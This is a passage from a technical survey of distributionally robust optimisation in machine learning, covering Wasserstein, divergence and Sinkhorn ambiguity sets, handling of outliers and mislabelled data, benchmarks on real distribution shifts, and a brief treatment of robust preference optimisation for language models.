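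These are small planning problems in which the modeller knows either the size or the direction of the shift. They do show that protection from the same radius can sacrifice little performance in one problem and too much in another.

### Mixing ordinary and robust training

Tsang and Shehadeh (2024), in *On the Trade-Off Between Distributional Belief and Ambiguity*, object that worst-case distributions often sit on a few points even when the true distribution is continuous. Their model keeps the adversary but gives it less weight:

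$$\min_\theta\;(1-\eta)\,\mathbb{E}_{P_N}[\ell(\theta;z)]+\eta\sup_{Q\in\mathcal B}\mathbb{E}_Q[\ell(\theta;z)],\qquad 0\le\eta\le1$$

Here 𝓑 is any ambiguity set, such as a Wasserstein ball. At η = 0 this is ordinary training, and at η = 1 it is fully robust. For η between 0 and 1, it is the same as robust training over the mixtures (1 − η)P_N + ηQ, which leave a share 1 − η of the data's probability mass in place.

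Tsang and Shehadeh prove that, under mild assumptions, some η makes the optimal value an unbiased estimate of the true optimal value. For example, if ordinary training underestimates the achievable loss on average and robust training overestimates it, an η in between removes the bias, because the average estimate moves continuously from one to the other as η rises. But the right η depends on the unknown distribution, and an unbiased loss estimate does not guarantee a better model.

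For the linear classifier with hinge loss, the mixture is equivalent to a ball of radius ηε, since both give the average loss plus ηε‖w‖_*. The two approaches differ when the penalty isn't proportional to the radius. For instance, with the zero-one loss and a separate limit on how far each example can move, the mixture averages the ordinary error and the robust error, whereas moving the examples within a smaller limit might add no errors.

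The mixture gives weaker protection against shifts that affect everybody. Sensor drift moves every input, so no mixture with η below 1 matches the resulting distribution, even if 𝓑 contains it. The mixture also doesn't make the adversary's distribution more realistic. For a given model, the worst Q is the same as before but has less weight.

### Tests on real shifts

*On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2023) tested 22 methods, in more than 86,000 model configurations, on tables of census and traffic data. Most of the shifts were natural, such as training on one American state and testing on another. The ranking of methods changed from shift to shift, and the robust methods were sensitive to their settings.

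Wang et al. (2026) expanded Liu and colleagues' benchmark to 172 pairs of distributions and 45 methods. The robust methods did no better than ordinary ones, and the type of model and its tuning mattered more than the ambiguity set or its radius. This counts against the idea that a better radius would make robust training outperform ordinary training on such data. The finding covers several kinds of robust methods, so it doesn't settle the question for Wasserstein balls in particular, and it doesn't show that robustness made the models worse.

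The 2023 results suggest why the methods gained so little. In 87% of the 169 pairs where accuracy fell by more than 8 points, a change in how labels depend on inputs accounted for over half of the fall. An adversary who moves inputs and keeps their labels also changes that relationship, but there is no particular reason for the change to match the real one. For example, a model that predicted income from Californian data was 81.7% accurate in California and 71.4% accurate in Puerto Rico. When Liu and colleagues added a variable for English proficiency, accuracy rose to 79.7% in Puerto Rico and barely changed in California, at 81.8%. Most of the loss therefore came from a missing variable, which no choice of radius could have supplied.

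Researchers have also applied Wasserstein balls to language models. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a model on pairs of responses to the same prompt, raising the probability of the one people preferred relative to the other. In *Robust LLM Alignment via Distributionally Robust Direct Preference Optimization*, Xu, Vemuri and colleagues (2025) developed two robust versions of DPO, one with a Wasserstein ball around the whole data set of comparisons and one with a Kullback–Leibler ball. They trained Llama models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters on preferences generated by one automated scorer, then evaluated them on different objectives. They report both robust versions consistently outperformed ordinary DPO. *Optimal Transport Meets Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes Sahu and Wells's similar extension of REBEL, another preference method.

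*TPO* reports "superior or competitive" performance across several kinds of shift. Its treatment of preferences shows where a cost could arise. Let m be the model's margin in favour of the preferred response, so that the DPO loss is log(1 + e^(−m)). Reversing the label adds exactly m to this loss. If the adversary may reverse it with probability ρ, the worst-case loss for a positive margin is

$$\log(1+e^{-m})+\rho m$$

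With ρ = 0.1, this is lowest when the model gives the response labelled as preferred a 90% chance of being preferred. That caution is sensible if one label in ten is wrong, but it lowers the model's confidence needlessly if all the labels are right.

These reported gains were measured under shifted preferences, so they don't show whether robustness reduces accuracy when preferences stay the same. The theory allows for such a loss. For a simplified class of models, Xu and colleagues prove that the error in the robust parameters shrinks at least as fast as n^(−1/4). At that rate, halving the error would take sixteen times as much data, compared with four times at the usual n^(−1/2) rate, though the real error may shrink faster. *Mathematical Programming in Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) lists lower average usefulness among the possible drawbacks of robust DPO, along with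 a transport cost that may not reflect what people consider similar. Measuring any loss of accuracy would require a comparison on unshifted preferences at the same radius that produced the gains under shift.

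## Outliers and mislabelled examples

Wrong labels and faulty measurements are a problem even if the population never shifts, because the adversary starts from the observed data. Critics object that robust training cannot distinguish a hard but genuine example from a corrupted one. A photograph may have a high loss because the training data contain few blond men, or because a dark-haired man was mislabelled as blond. The adversary uses only losses and distances, which can be the same in both cases.

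How much an outlier harms robust training depends on what the adversary is allowed to do. Suppose nine readings of a quantity are 0 and a tenth, from a faulty instrument, is 10. The model is a single number θ, trained with squared error. Ordinary training returns the mean, 1, although the correct answer is 0. An adversary that reweights examples, as in CVaR at tail level 0.2, can put half of the probability on the faulty reading, so robust training returns 5. An order-2 Wasserstein adversary with radius ε can raise the root mean square error by exactly ε whatever θ is, so robust training returns 1 at every radius.

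Reweighting therefore amplifies the fault, while transport leaves the model as wrong as ordinary training would. Transport also doesn't amplify the fault in a linear classifier with the hinge loss and order 1, because the Wasserstein ball only adds a penalty on the weights and every example still counts for 1/N in the average loss. In the earlier regression example, one large error took most of the order-2 budget, but the examples' relative influence stayed the same. In a neural network, however, transport can amplify a fault if the adversary moves a bad example to where the loss is steeper.

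### Why reweighting can return the ordinary classifier

Hu, Niu and colleagues (2018), in *Does Distributionally Robust Supervised Learning Give Robust Classifiers?*, gave the proof, mentioned earlier, that under the zero-one loss an f-divergence ball leads to the same classifier as ordinary training. Because f is convex, the adversary does best by giving all the wrong examples one weight and all the right ones another, lower weight. If the ordinary error is e and the divergence may not exceed δ, the worst-case error is the largest p that satisfies

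$$e\,f\!\left(\frac{p}{e}\right)+(1-e)\,f\!\left(\frac{1-p}{1-e}\right)\le\delta$$

The classifier affects this formula only through e, and p rises with e until it reaches 1. For the Kullback–Leibler divergence and δ = 0.5, an ordinary error of 10% becomes a worst-case error of about 50%, 20% becomes 66%, and anything above 61% becomes 100%. Below that ceiling, classifiers have the same ranking under both error rates, so choosing the model with the lowest worst-case error means choosing the one with the lowest ordinary error.

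The ranking can reverse in a Wasserstein ball, because the examples' distances from the decision boundary matter. Suppose classifier A makes no mistakes but has 30% of the examples at a distance of 0.01 from its boundary, while classifier B gets 5% wrong and has the rest at a distance of 1. With order 1 and a radius of 0.003, the robust error is 30% for A and 5.3% for B. An f-divergence adversary cannot increase A's error, since A has no errors to reweight.

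In practice, classifiers train on a smooth surrogate such as the logistic loss. Hu and colleagues show that with unlimited data and a model flexible enough to represent any function, robust training on a standard surrogate still gives the classifier with the lowest error on the training distribution. (Some solutions may differ on inputs to which the adversary gives no weight.)

Their theorem for finite data and restricted models applies when each prediction is a single score. In that case, any stationary point of robust training (a point where the gradient is zero) is also a stationary point of ordinary training with a steeper loss. This is because the adversary's weight on an example never falls as the example's loss rises, and multiplying the loss gradient by such a weight gives the gradient of a steeper loss.

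Under the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the weights are proportional to exp(ℓ/γ), where δ determines γ. If γ is 1, the logistic loss log(1 + e^(−r)) becomes 1 + e^(−r), which is the exponential loss plus a constant. Under the logistic loss, a badly misclassified example with a score of −5 has a gradient 3.7 times as large as a correctly classified one with a score of 1. Under the exponential loss, the ratio is 403, so a single mislabelled example can have more influence than hundreds of correctly labelled ones.

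The theorem doesn't prove that the two kinds of training return the same classifier, because a restricted model may fit differently under a steeper loss. In regression, where training and testing use the same loss, Hu and colleagues accept that a steeper loss may give real protection but warn that outliers can dominate that loss.

They blame the adversary's freedom to weight each example separately. Their alternative, like Group DRO, lets the adversary change only the weights of user-defined groups, so a bad example gains weight only if its whole group does. They compared the methods on eight data sets, using linear models, the Kullback–Leibler divergence with δ = 0.5, and 50 random training/test splits. The groups in the table are the classes, and "worst shares" means the error after an adversary changes the class proportions.

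| Data set | Ordinary training | Reweighted examples | Reweighted groups | Ordinary, worst shares | Examples, worst shares | Groups, worst shares |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blood | 22.4% | 26.7% | 33.4% | 62.3% | 53.5% | 36.7% |
| Adult | 15.3% | 15.4% | 18.7% | 30.4% | 30.4% | 19.1% |
| Satimage | 25.2% | 30.8% | 32.2% | 39.5% | 47.9% | 39.6% |
| Letter | 14.3% | 15.2% | 19.3% | 36.6% | 34.7% | 22.5% |

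Reweighting examples raised the ordinary error on all eight data sets. By the zero-one theorem, it therefore also raised the worst-case error over the f-divergence ball, which robust training was supposed to lower. Under the worst class shares, it had a higher error than ordinary training on five data sets and a lower error on two. Reweighting groups lowered the error under the worst class shares on seven of the eight, but raised the ordinary error on the blood data by 11 points. Hu and colleagues suggest that outliers explain the poor results of reweighting examples, but they didn't test this.

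### Discarding the highest losses

Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2021), in *DORO*, did test it, training small neural networks on 5,049 records from the COMPAS reoffending data. Training with CVaR or a χ² ball gave lower accuracy than ordinary training, both on average and for the worst of four demographic groups, and accuracy jumped up and down during training. They then fitted an ordinary model, removed the 200 records with the highest losses, and repeated this until they had removed 1,000. On the remaining 4,049, both robust methods became accurate and stable. When they flipped 20% of the remaining labels, the problems returned, while ordinary training got only slightly worse.

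The label flips are the stronger evidence because the experimenters knew which labels were wrong. The 1,000 records they removed, by contrast, probably included many correct ones about people whose behaviour was hard to predict.

DORO, short for distributional and outlier robust optimisation, makes the removal part of training. Let κ be the fraction of the data that the modeller suspects of being corrupted. At each step, the algorithm does the following:

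1. Compute the loss of every example in the current batch.
2. Set aside the fraction κ with the highest losses.
3. Find the worst-case loss over the rest, using CVaR or a χ² ball.
4. Update the model to lower that worst-case loss.

The algorithm ranks losses again in every batch, so it never permanently removes an example from the data. For the ten readings and κ = 0.1, the method discards the reading of 10 and returns 0. The published rule rounds down the number of examples to discard, so with κ = 0.005 it discards nothing from a batch of fewer than 200.

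The supporting theory assumes that a fraction κ of the training distribution is arbitrary and the rest is clean. If the loss has a bounded mean square on the clean data, the model's CVaR on that data exceeds the lowest achievable CVaR by at most a constant times √κ, and no method can guarantee a better rate. Reducing κ by a factor of 100 therefore reduces the bound only by a factor of 10.

Another theorem bounds the loss of the worst group, but the bound is loose when groups are small. It is never below (3σ/α)√(κ/(1 − κ)), where α is the smallest group's share and σ² is the limit on the mean square loss. If the smallest group's share is 0.8% and κ = 0.5%, this is 27σ. The limit on the mean square loss alone implies a tighter bound of σ/√α, or about 11σ.

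The experiments are more encouraging. Besides COMPAS, Zhai and colleagues used the CelebA photographs and CivilComments, which contains 269,038 online comments labelled for toxicity. The table gives accuracy on the worst group, averaged over five or ten runs.

| Method | COMPAS | CelebA | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 68.8% | 53.9% | 64.6% |
| CVaR | 68.2% | 66.4% | 63.9% |
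| CVaR with trimming | 69.1% | 72.2% | 68.0% |
| χ² ball | 67.3% | 67.8% | 65.6% |
| χ² ball with trimming | 69.2% | 68.3% | 67.2% |

Trimming improved every robust result, though several gains are within the margin of error. It also made training steadier. On CelebA, the standard deviation of CVaR's worst-group accuracy across passes through the data fell from 21.5 to 16.8 points, still well above the 8.6 of ordinary training. Even with trimming, robust training had lower average accuracy than ordinary training. For the χ² ball on CelebA, average accuracy was 83.9% without trimming and 82.2% with it, compared with 95.0% for ordinary training.

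The training algorithm doesn't use group labels, but Zhai and colleagues used them on validation data to choose which model to keep. They tried several ways of choosing without the labels and found none satisfactory, so these gains will probably be smaller for a modeller who doesn't know the groups.

### When the discarded examples are genuine

On CelebA, with CVaR at tail level 0.2, worst-group accuracy rose as κ increased to 0.005 and then fell. Zhai and colleagues conjecture that about 0.5% of the data is noise. But the smallest group makes up only about 0.8% of the data, so accuracy could also have fallen because trimming began to discard too many of its members. The experiment cannot distinguish between these explanations because nobody checked which discarded labels were wrong.

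Trimming works only if corrupted examples have higher losses than hard genuine ones. Suppose 0.5% of the data is corrupted, a group of genuine examples makes up another 0.8%, and all of these examples have the same high loss. Corrupted examples are then 38% of the high-loss set. If the algorithm discards 0.5% of the data, choosing at random among the ties, most of the discarded examples are genuine, and corrupted examples are still about 38% of the high-loss examples that remain.

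The effect of discarding genuine data is easier to calculate for tail risk. The exponential and power-law losses from the discussion of CVaR both have mean 1. If every loss is genuine, discarding the highest thousandth before computing CVaR at level 0.001 lowers the result from 7.9 to 6.5 for the exponential distribution, and from 10 to 5.9 for the power law with index 3. Trimming therefore removes more of the risk when the tail is heavy, which is when an insurer most needs to measure it. No choice of κ avoids this if the largest claims are real.

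Several methods use other information to distinguish noisy examples from difficult ones. In *Geometry-Calibrated DRO*, Liu, Wu and colleagues (2024) attribute over-pessimism to an excessive focus on noisy samples, which they say causes low-confidence predictions and poor parameter estimates. Their regression method adds calibration terms that depend on the geometry of the data. As in Duchi and colleagues' method, location is useful because an isolated high loss is more likely to be noise than a cluster of high losses is.

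Liu and colleagues also connect their objective to the Helmholtz free energy of physics, which is energy minus temperature times entropy. The Kullback–Leibler adversary has a similar trade-off when a penalty replaces the limit on divergence. It maximises the expected loss minus γ times the divergence, so a larger γ, like a higher temperature, keeps the weights more even. Liu and colleagues report that their method outperforms conventional robust methods. However, geometry cannot always distinguish errors from genuine examples, because a genuine example with no similar neighbours looks like an isolated error.

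For known subpopulations, *Algorithmic Bias and Data Bias* (2021) proposes subtracting a calibration constant from each one's loss. The constant can be the loss of a model trained on that subpopulation alone. Suppose subpopulation A has a loss of 0.55, of which 0.50 is unavoidable, and subpopulation B has a loss of 0.40, of which 0.10 is unavoidable. Without calibration, the adversary concentrates on A because its loss is higher, although the model can improve there by at most 0.05. Subtracting the unavoidable losses shifts the adversary to B, where the model can improve by up to 0.30. This corrects for noise that affects a whole subpopulation, but it does not identify individual wrong labels.

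The same concern arises in recommendation systems. *Distributionally Robust Graph Out-of-Distribution Recommendation via Diffusion Model* (2025) finds that existing robust methods for graph data give noise more weight, and adds an entropy term to prevent extreme weights. By contrast, *Towards Robust Alignment of Language Models* (Wu, Xie and colleagues, 2024) reports that a robust version of direct preference optimisation improved language models' responses with both noisy and clean preference data. Its method has a parameter that controls how far training relies on each preference pair, so the result does not show that robust training works on noisy data when the adversary can reweight examples without restriction.

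### Removing probability before measuring distance

Enlarging a Wasserstein ball is a poor defence against outliers. If a fault displaces 1% of the examples by 1,000, it adds about 10 to the order-1 distance between the observed and the clean data. The ball then needs a radius of about 10 to allow for the fault, which lets the adversary move every example by 10. At order 2, the radius would have to be about 100.

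*Outlier-Robust Wasserstein DRO* (Nietert, Goldfeld and Shafiee) instead removes the fraction κ of probability that contributes most to the transport cost and measures the distance between what remains. With κ at 1%, the displaced examples no longer count toward the distance, so the radius only has to cover smaller errors.

This is not enough by itself, because the adversary can choose which probability to remove, and it gains most by removing low-loss examples. In the example with ten readings, suppose κ is 0.1 and the radius is zero. The adversary removes one of the zeros, which raises the faulty reading's share from 1/10 to 1/9 and the robust estimate from 1 to 1.11.

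The method therefore also limits how widely a candidate distribution can spread around a central point z₀, which comes from a trimmed mean of the data. Suppose z₀ is 0 and the mean squared distance from it is capped at σ² = 1. The reading of 10 can then have a probability of at most 1/100, and the robust estimate falls to 0.1. Unlike in ordinary training, a more extreme outlier does less harm. If the faulty reading were 1,000, its probability could be at most one in a million, and the estimate would be 0.001.

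The worst-case loss has a dual form similar to the one for a standard Wasserstein ball:

$$\min_{\lambda_1,\lambda_2\ge0}\;\lambda_1\sigma^2+\lambda_2\varepsilon^p+\mathrm{CVaR}_{1-\kappa}\Big(\sup_{z'}\big[\ell(z')-\lambda_1\|z'-z_0\|^2-\lambda_2\|z'-z_i\|^p\big]\Big)$$

Here λ₂ is the usual penalty on transport, and λ₁ penalises distance from the centre. CVaR replaces the average over examples because the adversary drops the fraction κ with the smallest net gain. For many convex losses, Nietert and colleagues turn this into a convex problem that standard solvers can handle.

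Their guarantee for order 1 assumes that the clean data have a variance of at most 1 in every direction. The trained model's excess error is then at most a constant times

$$L\big(\varepsilon+\sqrt{d\,\kappa}\big)$$

where d is the number of dimensions and L is the steepest slope of the best model's loss. Up to a constant factor, no method can guarantee less for all such problems. With 1% contamination, √(dκ) is 0.32 in ten dimensions and 3.2 in a thousand. If the best model's loss depends on only k directions in the data, k replaces d. Lighter tails help as well. For data with tails no heavier than a normal distribution's, the contamination term in ten dimensions falls from 0.32 to about 0.04. The radius must also cover sampling error, so the dependence on dimension described in the previous section remains.

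In the main simulation, the clean outcomes follow an exact linear relation. Nietert and colleagues multiplied the inputs of a random tenth of the examples by C and their outcomes by −C², then shifted every outcome by 0.1. Apart from that shift, the corrupted examples follow a line C times as steep as the true one, in the opposite direction. Under absolute error, an example with inputs C times as large has C times the influence. In a large sample, ordinary training therefore fits the corrupted line instead of the true one once 0.1C exceeds 0.9, which happens when C exceeds 9. Beyond that point the excess error grows with C, and when C is large, the penalty from a Wasserstein radius of 0.1 is too small to prevent this.

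With C = 8, ten dimensions and 10 to 100 examples, the outlier-robust method had a low excess error when κ was the true 10% or twice that. Halving or doubling the radius made little difference. The advantage over standard Wasserstein training was smaller in a classification test with the hinge loss. The damage is limited there because a classifier with all weights at zero has a loss of 1 on any data. Ordinary training therefore has an average loss of at most 1 over all the training examples, and at most 1/0.9, or about 1.1, on the clean 90%. All the data are artificial, and the corrupted examples lie far from the rest, so the tests don't show how the method treats a genuine group that also lies far from the centre.

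If the 10 among the ten readings is genuine, the true mean is 1 and the mean square is 10, so a modeller who sets σ² at 1 will get a mean of 0.1 instead. Nietert and colleagues prove that knowing either κ or σ, up to a constant factor, is enough to match the guarantee if the modeller also knows the size of the smaller errors. If both κ and σ are unknown, no method can reliably distinguish outliers from genuine data. The critics' objection is therefore mathematically correct for this kind of contamination, and modellers can address it only with outside knowledge.

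Knowing how the noise arises can help more. Hsieh and Gan (2025), in *Is Noisy Data a Blessing in Disguise?*, assume a known noise mechanism, such as a sensor whose error distribution the manufacturer has measured. Their ambiguity set contains the clean distributions that fall within a Wasserstein ball around the observed data once the noise is applied. If independent noise with variance 1 produces readings with variance 5, the set is centred on clean distributions with variance near 4. A standard ball is centred on the noisy readings, so its centre still includes the variance added by the noise. *Noise Tolerance of Distributionally Robust Learning* finds that standard Wasserstein training does not improve robustness to such additive noise when the regression function is not convex or Lipschitz.

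### Corrupted training data and corrupted future data

These methods draw on robust statistics, where Peter Huber introduced a model of contamination in 1964 in which a small fraction of the data may come from any distribution. *Bulk-Calibrated Credal Ambiguity Sets* (Chen, Berrett and colleagues, 2026) connects this model to distributional robustness by distinguishing contaminated training data from contaminated future data. If a fraction κ of the training data is contaminated, removing some of the probability leaves the clean distribution. If the training data are clean but future data may be contaminated, the adversary adds probability instead. A ball in total variation distance, which measures how much probability differs between two distributions, allows both removal and addition.

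The earlier example of ten losses (eight of 0.1, one of 2 and one of 4) shows the difference. Their average is 0.68. Suppose κ is 0.1 and the highest possible loss is 10.

| The adversary may | Worst-case loss | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Remove probability | CVaR at level 1 − κ | 0.74 |
| Add probability | (1 − κ) × average + κ × highest possible loss | 1.61 |
| Do both | (1 − κ) × CVaR at level 1 − κ + κ × highest possible loss | 1.67 |

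If the loss is unbounded, the last two are infinite for any positive κ. Chen and colleagues avoid this by estimating a "bulk" region that contains most of the clean distribution. The adversary may add probability only inside the bulk, and a separate bound, based on an assumption about the tail's moments, covers the rest. They report that their method performs better on new data than standard robust methods in a newsvendor problem with heavy-tailed demand, in predicting Californian house prices after a geographical shift, and in classifying CivilComments data after a demographic shift.

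The bulk region again requires a trade-off between excluding absurd cases and protecting rare ones. The method uses held-out examples to certify how much of the population the bulk contains. With 1,000 held-out examples and 95% confidence, it can certify at most 95.7%, so a group that makes up 4% of the population could lie entirely outside the bulk. Certifying 99.5%, enough to rule out excluding an entire group the size of CelebA's smallest, requires about 74,000 held-out examples.

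Group structure offers a different compromise. *Robust Learning of A Group DRO Neuron* (Cao, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies a single neuron with squared loss when the labels may contain arbitrary errors and an adversary can change the weights of known groups. The paper proves guarantees for both problems at once, even though the loss is not convex. A single neuron is far simpler than the networks in the CelebA experiments, but the result shows that protecting the worst-off group and tolerating bad labels are compatible when the modeller knows the groups.

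## Keeping the worst case realistic

Even when every label and measurement is right, the adversary can move genuine examples to places where no real data occur. Suppose two photographs are identical except that a bird is on the left in one and on the right in the other. The midpoint between them in pixel space shows two half-transparent birds. That image is unrealistic, but it is half as far from the first photograph as the second one is, so the adversary can reach it at a lower transport cost.

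Liu, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization with Data Geometry*, blame over-pessimism on the use of straight-line distance, which ignores the shape of the data. Real data often lie near a manifold, a curved surface with far fewer dimensions than the raw inputs. Distributions away from the manifold tend to break the real relation between inputs and labels, so they tend to have the highest losses, and training concentrates on them.

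Critics also object that the worst-case distribution may be supported on as few as N + 1 points. Wang, Gao and Xie (2021), in *Sinkhorn Distributionally Robust Optimization*, doubt that a Wasserstein ball guards against the right distributions when the true one is continuous. Feng and Li (2026), in *Sinkhorn Distributionally Robust State Estimation via System Level Synthesis*, go further, saying that the discrete worst case leads to over-pessimism.

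Discreteness alone can't cause the pessimism, at least for a continuous loss. If the adversary replaces each point of a worst-case distribution with a very narrow bell curve, the transport cost and the expected loss hardly change, so smooth distributions in the ball can come as close as desired to the worst-case loss. Reducing the pessimism requires limiting how narrow the peaks are or where they can be.

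### Matching an unlabelled sample

Frogner, Claici and colleagues (2019), in *Incorporating Unlabeled Data into Distributionally-Robust Learning*, start from a failure of the standard method. They trained robust logistic regression on 20 labelled examples from the Wisconsin breast cancer data with increasing radii. The classifier's confidence (the higher of its two class probabilities) fell to 0.5 for every input while the radius was still much smaller than the distance from the 20 examples to the test data. Test performance was best when the radius was about 1% of that distance.

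A classifier that always predicts 50–50 has a loss of log 2 on every example, so the adversary can't raise its loss. Robust training produces this classifier once the adversary can push the loss of every other classifier above log 2. With order 1, fixed labels, unbounded inputs and classes of equal size, this happens when the radius reaches a quarter of the distance between the class means. At that radius, the penalty on the weights cancels the benefit of moving them away from zero.

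Suppose there are 30 inputs, each normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1 within each class, and the class means are 4 apart. The best classifier misclassifies only about 2% of cases, but robust training stops producing a useful classifier at a radius of 1. With 20 labelled examples, a new case is typically about 6 away from the nearest example, so a ball that contains the true distribution needs a radius of about 6 or more.

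Frogner and colleagues keep the ball but add two constraints:

$$\Big\{Q:\;W(Q,P_N)\le\varepsilon,\quad Q_X=P_X,\quad \underline p_k\le Q(y=k)\le\overline p_k\ \text{for each label } k\Big\}$$

The adversary must choose a distribution Q whose input distribution, Q_X, matches P_X, the distribution of a large unlabelled sample. The share of each label under Q must also lie in a given interval. The adversary can therefore no longer choose the inputs, only their labels.

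For example, suppose there is one labelled example from class A at 0, one from class B at 10, and unlabelled inputs at 1, 2, 8 and 9. Use order 1 and an infinite label cost. The lowest transport cost for matching the unlabelled inputs is 1.5, achieved by sending A to 1 and 2 and B to 8 and 9. With a radius of 1.5, this is the only distribution in the constrained set, and a classifier that switches at 5 has a worst-case error of zero. Without the constraint to match the unlabelled inputs, the adversary could move 30% of the probability to the boundary. With a radius of 2.1, the worst-case error is 10% with the constraint and 42% without it. Below 1.5 the constrained set is empty, which the modeller can detect because the dual value falls without limit.

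In experiments on real data sets, Frogner and colleagues gave both methods the smallest radius at which the ball contained the full data set, which stood in for the true distribution. On all but one data set, the standard method assigned both classes equal probability even with 1,000 labelled examples, and its bound guaranteed no better performance than a coin toss. On every data set, there were some sample sizes at which the standard method failed in this way but the constrained method, which used the unlabelled data, gave a useful classifier and an informative bound. This was true whether they supplied the exact label shares or only 95% confidence intervals from the labelled examples, although exact shares could give informative bounds with fewer labels.

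A modeller doesn't know the right radius in practice. Frogner and colleagues suggest the largest one at which the classifier stays confident, for example with a median confidence of 0.7 on the unlabelled inputs. In their tests, this radius was often large enough to contain the true distribution, and performance stayed flat as the radius grew, until confidence collapsed. Cross-validation, by contrast, selects a small radius for the standard method, and they found that a classifier trained at one radius could perform poorly on distributions only slightly further away.

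The constraint is reliable only if the unlabelled sample represents the inputs the model will receive in use. If a hospital collects unlabelled images from its old scanner and then buys a new one, the ambiguity set excludes the new images at every radius, because enlarging the ball does not loosen the constraint on inputs, and the bound no longer applies. Collecting unlabelled images from the new scanner would help, because the learner could use them to estimate how the inputs have changed.

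### Letting probability flow only between neighbours

Liu and colleagues' method needs no extra data. Their adversary reweights the training examples, but probability can pass only along the edges of a graph that joins each example to its k nearest neighbours. The distance between two sets of weights is the least effort needed to turn one into the other by such a flow. This geometric Wasserstein distance has no convenient formula, so the algorithm starts from equal weights and repeats the following update a fixed number of times:

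$$p_i\leftarrow p_i+\alpha\sum_{j\sim i} w_{ij}\,\kappa_{ij}\Big[(\ell_i-\ell_j)+\beta\,(\log p_j-\log p_i)\Big]$$

The sum is over the neighbours j of example i. α is the step size, w_ij is the weight of the edge between i and j, and κ_ij is the probability at the end the flow leaves. The first term in the brackets moves probability towards higher losses, and the second, with a small β, evens out the probabilities.

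Suppose examples A, B and C form a chain, so probability from A can reach C only through B. Their losses are 1, 2 and 4, and each starts with a probability of 1/3. The edge weights are 1, β is zero and α is 0.1. In the first step, 0.033 flows from A to B and 0.067 from B to C, which leaves probabilities of 0.30, 0.30 and 0.40. After the second step, the probabilities are 0.27, 0.27 and 0.46.

This protects against isolated noise. If a mislabelled example has a loss of 10 and everything around it has a loss of 1, it quickly absorbs its neighbours' probability. After that, only the small β term brings in more, because the surrounding examples have equal losses and so no loss difference drives probability in from further away. But the protection depends on stopping the flow early. If the flow ran forever on a connected graph, the weights would become proportional to exp(ℓ/β), as they do under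 a Kullback–Leibler penalty, and the edges would no longer affect them.

Liu and colleagues tested the method on a simulated regression with 10,000 examples and ten inputs. Five inputs help determine the outcome, four are noise, and one is misleading. The misleading input rises with the outcome in 95% of the training examples and falls as the outcome rises in the other 5%. In the test data it always falls as the outcome rises, and does so more reliably than in training. The table gives root mean square errors. For its last column, the researchers added errors to the outcomes of 20 training examples.

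| Method | Training majority | Test data | Test data, after training with noisy outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.34 | 0.89 | 0.88 |
| Wasserstein ball | 0.34 | 0.89 | 0.88 |
| χ² ball | 0.41 | 0.76 | 0.85 |
| Kullback–Leibler ball | 0.37 | 0.72 | 0.86 |
| Geometric Wasserstein | 0.49 | 0.50 | 0.55 |

The comparison with the standard Wasserstein ball is weak evidence about the effect of geometry, because that ball is poorly suited to changes in group size. The two divergence balls are better comparisons, since their adversaries also reweight examples but don't use the graph. The geometric method beat both by a wide margin, but had a higher error on the majority group.

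It also did well in classification. On coloured digits, where the colour associated with each label switched between training and testing, its test accuracy was 69.6%, compared with 42.0% for the next best method and 11.6% for ordinary training. On radar signals where one class is harder to recognise, its accuracy on the hard class was 74.1%, compared with 63.0% for the Wasserstein ball and 48.1% for ordinary training. On the easy class, it was one percentage point more accurate than ordinary training.

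All of these tests reweight kinds of examples already in the training data. The adversary cannot create new inputs, so the method offers no protection against a new scanner whose images look unlike any training image. If the graph has disconnected pieces, each piece keeps its total probability, so the adversary cannot increase the weight of a minority group that forms its own piece. With too many edges (k = 100), the two groups in the regression began to merge on the graph, and the test error rose from 0.50 to 0.68.

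Liu and colleagues prove that the final weights come close to the worst case within the distance the flow has covered. But the number of steps determines this distance only indirectly, and the distance changes whenever the model does. So a modeller can't choose a radius in advance, and two models trained with the same number of steps may have faced adversaries of different strength.

### Spreading each example with an entropy term

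The Sinkhorn ambiguity sets of Wang, Gao and Xie limit how narrow the peaks can be. A distribution Q belongs to the set if

$$\min_\pi\Big\{\mathbb E_\pi\big[d(z,z')^p\big]+h\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi\,\|\,P_N\times\nu\big)\Big\}\le\varepsilon^p$$

where π ranges over the transport plans from the data to Q, KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, and ν is a reference distribution that the modeller chooses. The plan P_N × ν would spread every example over the whole of ν, wherever the example started. Other plans incur a charge for departing from it, and h sets the size of the charge.

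In *Sinkhorn Ambiguity Sets for Distributionally Robust Control*, Cescon, Martin and Ferrari-Trecate (2026) show that this set always lies inside the Wasserstein ball with the same budget and shrinks as h grows. In the limit, it contains only ν, or is empty if spreading the data over ν would exceed the budget.

In the worst case, the probability from example i spreads out with a density proportional to

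$$\exp\!\Big(\frac{\ell(z)-\lambda^*d(z_i,z)^p}{\lambda^*h}\Big)\,\nu(z)$$

The numerator is the loss minus the transport penalty. The ordinary adversary sends all the mass to the destination that maximises this difference, while the Sinkhorn adversary spreads the mass and favours better destinations, less strongly when h is large. In the dual, a smooth average over ν replaces the supremum. An algorithm can estimate this average by sampling, so the method works for many losses whose supremum is hard to find.

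With a single observation at 0, the loss ℓ(z) = z, order 2, a radius of 0.5 and a standard normal ν, the worst case is itself a normal distribution:

| h | Mean, which is also the worst-case loss | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (Wasserstein ball) | 0.50 | 0 |
| 0.01 | 0.47 | 0.07 |
| 0.1 | 0.31 | 0.22 |
| 0.2 | 0.10 | 0.30 |
| 0.25 | the set is empty | |

The worst-case loss falls because the adversary must use part of the budget for spreading. A Wasserstein ball with a radius of 0.31 would give the same worst-case loss as h = 0.1, so a comparison is fair only if the modeller tunes the radius of each set. Wang and colleagues compared the approach with ordinary training and with Wasserstein and Kullback–Leibler balls on newsvendor, portfolio and image-classification problems. They report that the approach consistently performed better on new data and ran faster.

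A smooth distribution can still be unrealistic. If ν is a normal distribution over pixel values, the worst case gives positive density to every possible image, including pure static. The worst case is realistic only if the modeller chooses a realistic ν.

The wrong ν can also exclude the true distribution, because every distribution in the set must have a density relative to ν. Nine of the insurer's ten policyholders had zero damage. A continuous ν excludes any distribution that gives zero damage a positive probability, which here includes the empirical distribution and probably the true one. Adding a point mass at zero to ν solves this. A normal ν also excludes all distributions with infinite variance, because their divergence from ν is infinite. This is dangerous for an insurer with heavy-tailed claims.

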